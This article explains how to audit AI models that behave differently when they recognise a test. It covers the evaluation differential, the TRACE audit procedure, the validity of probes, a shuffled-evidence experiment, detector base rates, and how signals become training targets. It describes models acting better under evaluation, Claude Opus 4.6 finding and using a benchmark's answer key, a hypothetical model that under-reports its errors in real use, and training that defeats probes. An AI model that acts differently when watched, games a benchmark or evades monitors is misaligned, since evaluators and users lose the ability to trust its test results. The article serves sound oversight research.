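Vishwarupe and colleagues base the verdict on behaviour. Their evaluation differential, $ED = P_T - P_D$, is the rate of a behaviour in test-like contexts minus its rate in contexts that resemble ordinary use. An auditor estimates it separately for each behaviour, from four layers of evidence.

| Layer | What the auditor observes | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
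| Behavioural differential | Whether behaviour changes between the two kinds of context | Queries | Doesn't show why it changes |
| Verbalised recognition | The model writes that it is in a test | Outputs, ideally with raw reasoning | Misses unstated recognition, and training can suppress it |
| Latent recognition | Internal signs that the model represents a test | Model internals | The reading method may be invalid |
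| Context-cue sensitivity | Which features of the test change behaviour | Many queries | Can miss cues that act together |

Only latent recognition requires the developer's help, and it can't settle a claim about behaviour by itself.

An internal signal can still change the verdict under this scheme. Anthropic's NLA descriptions showed signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, in 16% of a set of destructive-coding tests, and in under 1% of real conversations. Nobody had measured whether the model acted differently in matched everyday tasks. Vishwarupe and colleagues don't fail the model on this evidence, but until someone runs that comparison, they suspend any claim, based on the test, that destructive actions are rare in real use.

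How much of a claim survives depends on its form. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised BrowseComp, a test of web research, then found the answer key and used it. The score still shows what the model can do under those conditions, but it is poor evidence of how well the model researches a user's question. A claim that a rate stays above or below a threshold can fail altogether. If higher rates are safer and the claim is $P_D \ge \tau$, it fails when

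$$ED > P_T - \tau$$

Suppose the developer of the office model claims that it reports at least 95% of its serious errors in real use. The test rate is 98%, so the claim fails if the differential is above 3 percentage points. The auditor rewrites the tasks to resemble real office work, runs 300 in each condition, and finds that the model reports 81% of its errors. The differential is 17 points, with a 95% interval of about 5 points each way, so the auditor should withdraw the claim about real use and keep only the claim about tests.

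Vishwarupe and colleagues turn this into a procedure called TRACE (Test-Recognition Audit for Claim Evaluation). The auditor first records the exact claim, the behaviour and the threshold, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards. Raters then try to tell the contexts apart without knowing which is which, and the auditor lists the features that distinguish them. Next, the auditor reruns the tasks in the ordinary contexts and removes the suspected cues one at a time. The scoring rule has to treat the same response alike in both contexts, because a grader that was stricter with one kind of transcript would itself create a difference in scores. The final report prints the original claim beside the restricted one, which makes it harder for a developer to quietly reword a claim until it passes.

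It matters a lot who decides what counts as ordinary use. A developer that chose the comparison contexts by itself could pick ones the model also treats as tests, which would shrink the differential towards zero. Vishwarupe and colleagues want independent auditors to be able to contest the choice. They have applied TRACE only to three published incidents, so nobody knows yet how well it works in a live audit.

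Even an honest auditor could choose contexts that fail to convince the model. A probe could help detect this without deciding the verdict. If it reads much higher on the rewritten office tasks than on real office work, the comparison has probably failed, and a small differential shouldn't be taken as reassurance.

### What a reading has to show

Lee and colleagues argue in a position paper that an account of a model's mechanism could be an evaluation in its own right, because two models can behave identically on a test while one relies on sound reasoning and the other on a brittle shortcut. But they require a claim about the mechanism to be falsifiable, meaning that some possible result would prove it wrong; reproducible across runs and kinds of input; and predictive, meaning that it specifies how the model will behave in untested conditions.

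Their main example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish using the masculine word for "doctor". Researchers find a neuron that causes the masculine word. If every doctor in their data is a man, they can't tell whether the neuron responds to the profession, which would be a bias, or to an explicit statement that the person is male, which would be ordinary grammar. They can decide only by testing sentences that separate the two explanations, such as one about a female doctor.

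The same ambiguity affects readings of evaluation awareness. A probe that responds to tests and one that responds to exam formatting will give the same reading on most benchmark questions, but different readings on a student's pasted homework, which looks like an exam but isn't a test of the model. The auditor should include such cases before trusting either interpretation.

Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against their standards. One family, concept bottleneck models, makes predictions using concepts that experts have labelled.

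| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family meets all three criteria. The ratings are the researchers' judgements rather than results of a common test, and they leave out activation oracles and NLAs. The "yes" for probes looks generous, since Noël could reverse a ranking of models by rewording the contrast prompts.

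The two proposals conflict less than they seem to. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept a reading if it predicts or explains a difference in behaviour, which is close to Lee and colleagues' third condition. The auditor of the office model could predict that error reporting will drop most on the tasks with the highest probe scores once the test cues are removed. If it does, the auditor can give the probe some weight in the verdict for this model and this behaviour. If error reporting drops equally on high-scoring and low-scoring tasks, the auditor should leave the probe out of the verdict, even if it accurately separates tests from real requests.

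### Access is not evidence

Companies have moved faster on giving evaluators access than on working out how to use it. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators while questions remain about the state of the science and the field's independence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the results of this access are useful.

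Part of the difficulty, as Cotra (2026) explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that auditors can verify a claim only if someone has made one that could turn out false, and companies don't yet make structured, standard claims about risk. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. An auditor working inside the company with access to every activation would still face both problems.

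Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* helps locate the missing step because it distinguishes the claim, the test, and the evidence that connects them. For the office model, the claim is about honesty with real users, but a probe tests whether activations resemble those from known test prompts. Collecting more activations would improve the test but would not provide evidence connecting it to the claim.

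An experiment published in July shows how easily a report can omit this step. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, write audit reports on 60 passages from AI laws and policies. The model had to identify the issues in each passage and cite evidence only where it directly supported a finding. For each passage, Yoo varied only the evidence supplied to the model.

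Ten evidence conditions produced 600 reports. In one, the auditor saw only the passage. In another, it also saw "surface" evidence, meaning key sentences from the passage with notes. Five conditions each supplied one kind of internal reading, taken from a second model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the passage. The other three supplied a combined package of internal readings, a hybrid of surface evidence and that package, and a shuffled control. The shuffled package looked like the combined one, but its readings came from a different passage, and nobody told the auditor this.

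Human reviewers gave scores from 1 to 5 to all 60 reports in four of the conditions. Higher scores are better except for misuse, which covers overreading evidence, citing too much of it and relying on irrelevant readings.

| Evidence supplied | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
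| Hybrid | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Shuffled internal | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

An average of 5.00 means that all 60 reports in the shuffled condition received the worst possible score for misuse. Yet 39 of them, or 65%, scored at least 4 for correctness, because the auditor could read the passage and work out most of the answer. Only 3 of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak. One report on Chinese rules for recommendation algorithms correctly covered part of a passage about confidentiality and complaints, but cited readings about transparency that belonged to another case. A reviewer who checked only whether the conclusions were sensible would have accepted many of these reports even though their evidence was worthless.

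The number of citations also didn't help distinguish the genuine internal package from the shuffled one. Reports cited about 10.1 items each with the genuine package and 9.7 with the shuffled one. The auditor tended to cite readable labels, including 93% of the available sparse autoencoder entries when they were relevant and 96% when they weren't.

Yoo also used activation patching to look for where Gemma's activations affected its answers to simple questions about a rule's force and about who holds authority. Yoo found an effect only for the questions about a rule's force, at the last token in two layers, and it disappeared when Yoo reworded the prompt. These results support much narrower claims than the broad labels the reports kept citing.

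The hybrid package produced the most useful reports, with usefulness rising in 17 cases and falling in 3 compared with surface evidence alone. But misuse rose in all 60. The hybrid package also contained about 23 items on average, compared with 3, so its advantage may come from quantity. The experiment used one small auditing model, and its task was to interpret a legal text, not to find out what a model is hiding. A stronger auditor might notice that the readings don't belong. Yoo didn't test whether human auditors would.

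The shuffled control would work just as well in model audits. Someone could secretly give the auditor readings from the wrong transcripts and see whether the verdict changes. If the auditor reaches the same conclusion with the same confidence, the conclusion did not depend on what the readings showed.

### How much one flag is worth

Suppose a behaviour occurs in 1 of every 1,000 transcripts, and a detector catches 90% of the cases and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. Among 100,000 transcripts, 100 contain the behaviour and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 that don't. Only 90 of the 1,089 flags are right, or about 8%. With $p$ for the true rate, $s$ for the share of cases caught and $f$ for the false-alarm rate, the share of correct flags is

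$$\frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)}$$

On a validation set where half the transcripts contain the behaviour, 99% of the same detector's flags would be right. An auditor therefore can't assume that a success rate from a balanced test set will hold in an audit where the behaviour is rare.

Counting flags doesn't solve the problem. A model that never misbehaves would produce 1,000 flags in 100,000 transcripts, compared with 1,089 for the model that does. An auditor would need about 100,000 transcripts to distinguish the two rates reliably, and would also have to know the false-alarm rate almost exactly. A rule that failed any model with at least one flag would fail practically every model.

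A second signal can help greatly, but only if its errors differ from the first signal's. The table shows what remains of the 1,089 flags when the auditor keeps only those that a second signal confirms.

| Second signal | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Equally accurate and independent | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| Confirms 95% of correct flags and half of false ones | 86 | 500 | 15% |
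| Repeats the first signal | 90 | 999 | 8% |

In terms of odds, where $B$ is the behaviour and $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the two flags,

$$\frac{P(B \mid F_1, F_2)}{P(\text{not } B \mid F_1, F_2)} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{s}{f} \times \frac{P(F_2 \mid B, F_1)}{P(F_2 \mid \text{not } B, F_1)}$$

The last fraction measures what the second signal adds. It is 90 for the independent signal, 1.9 for the overlapping one and 1 for the copy.

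A reading that repeats the transcript belongs near the bottom of the table. Suppose the first detector, a language model that reads transcripts, flags a short story in which a clerk hides a mistake. An NLA that describes the same tokens will probably also mention hiding a mistake, because that is what the story is about. The two agree, but both have responded to the same sentence. In the CHIVE test, hints from NLA descriptions barely improved transcript-only predictions, which suggests that this kind of overlap is common.

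An auditor can measure how much the two detectors' mistakes overlap by running the second detector on 300 transcripts that the first wrongly flagged. If the second flags about 3 of them, its mistakes are close to independent of the first's, but if it flags 150, its agreement adds very little evidence. People must first confirm that the original flags were wrong, which takes some labour.

Requiring two signals also misses more real cases: the independent pair misses 19 of the 100, while the first detector alone misses 10. For a grave behaviour, the auditor may prefer to examine every flag from the first detector. At ten minutes each, 1,089 flags would take about 180 hours, which a serious audit could manage. A counterfactual test on the most worrying flags would then provide evidence that doesn't come from another description of the same text.

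### When a signal becomes a target

All these calculations assume constant error rates, but the rates may change once a developer has a reason to lower the readings. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that measurements of AI affect what they measure. As developers and their systems learn what evaluators look for, scores can improve without the models becoming safer.

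For example, the probe in the invented model with two numbers per activation scored three times the first number plus the second, and classified scores above 9 as tests. The average test prompt was (4, 2) and the average real request was (1, 1). If the developer penalises high scores during training, the model might stop distinguishing tests from real requests. Alternatively, its activations for tests might move to around (1, 5), which scores 8. The probe would then classify the average test as a real request, even though the second number still clearly separates the two groups. The scores for tests fall below the threshold in both cases, so the fall doesn't show which one happened.

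A pass mark can have a similar effect even if nobody trains against the signal. Suppose a developer has 20 equally flawed versions of a model, and each has a 10% chance of passing because of measurement error. If the errors are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one version passes, and the developer can release it in good faith.

Stated recognition is just as vulnerable to training, and behavioural tests are vulnerable too. Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the published alignment benchmarks. Vishwarupe and colleagues prioritise behaviour partly because published methods for detecting recognition can become training targets, but they accept that a developer could also tune a model to the everyday contexts an auditor uses.

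Their remedy is to hold some probes and test contexts back from developers, replace them regularly and disclose the details in stages. Auditors could then also learn from comparing the known signals with the held-back ones. If the developer's own probe flags 20% of transcripts before training and 2% after, while a held-back probe goes only from 20% to 15%, training has probably improved the first probe's readings much more than it has improved the model.

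Internal signals are harder to withhold from the developer than test questions are. An auditor who must run a probe on the developer's server has to hand the probe over, unless a secure enclave keeps it private. Each published verdict also gives the developer a little information about what passed, so a withheld signal becomes less useful the more it is used. Secrecy also conflicts with Lee and colleagues' demand for reproducibility, because outsiders can't check a probe they can't see. The auditor could reduce that conflict by publishing a hash of the probe before the audit and the probe itself after retiring it. Vishwarupe and colleagues don't think such measures are enough, and say that stable behaviour ultimately has to come from alignment work rather than audits.

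### A checklist for audit reports

Readers need certain details from the audit report to judge how much a reading should count. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask embedded evaluators to be open about their methods, their findings and the nature of their access. TRACE's minimum requirements add the model version, sample sizes, excluded cases and available layers of evidence. These two sources and the experiments on auditing tools suggest five items for any report that relies on internal signals. The last column gives each item for the invented office audit.

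| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access held | Model version, internal values, interventions, time, and anything the developer refused | Probe scores at one layer and a steerable endpoint for the release candidate, over 20 working days; no saved activations |
| Tool validation | Error rates on cases unlike the training data, a shuffled control, and any use of the signal in training | The probe catches 90% of unfamiliar tests and wrongly flags 1% of real requests; the developer says it never trained against it |
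| Transcript-only comparison | How well the same auditor does without the readings | AUROC for predicting which tasks would change: 0.70 from transcripts, 0.72 with probe scores |
| Counterfactual check | What the auditor changed, the predicted result, the measured effect and the controls | Realistic contexts lowered error reporting from 98% to 81%; steering lowered it to 85%, and no control vector moved it by more than 3 points |
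| Null results | Every reading and test that found nothing, and the size of effect it could have missed | No blackmail in 300 steered runs, so a rate of up to about 1% remains possible |

Auditors could use the access levels that Charnock and colleagues propose as shorthand for part of the first item, but readers couldn't tell from a level alone which layers the auditor read or whether the auditor chose the steering vectors.

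Null results are the easiest to leave out of a report. An auditor who tries 20 readings misleads readers by reporting only the one that looked alarming or only the 19 that looked fine. A null result may also mean that the tool missed something. Lee and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders often find nothing on data unlike their training data, even when a model relies on a spurious pattern. The report should therefore state whether the tool had ever detected a known case under similar conditions.

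In the office example, the verdict is based on the drop from 98% to 81%, which the auditor measured from the model's behaviour. The steering results support the explanation that much of the drop is due to the model recognising the test. The probe improved the auditor's predictions by only 0.02, so the report should give it little weight, even though it may have first made the auditor suspicious.
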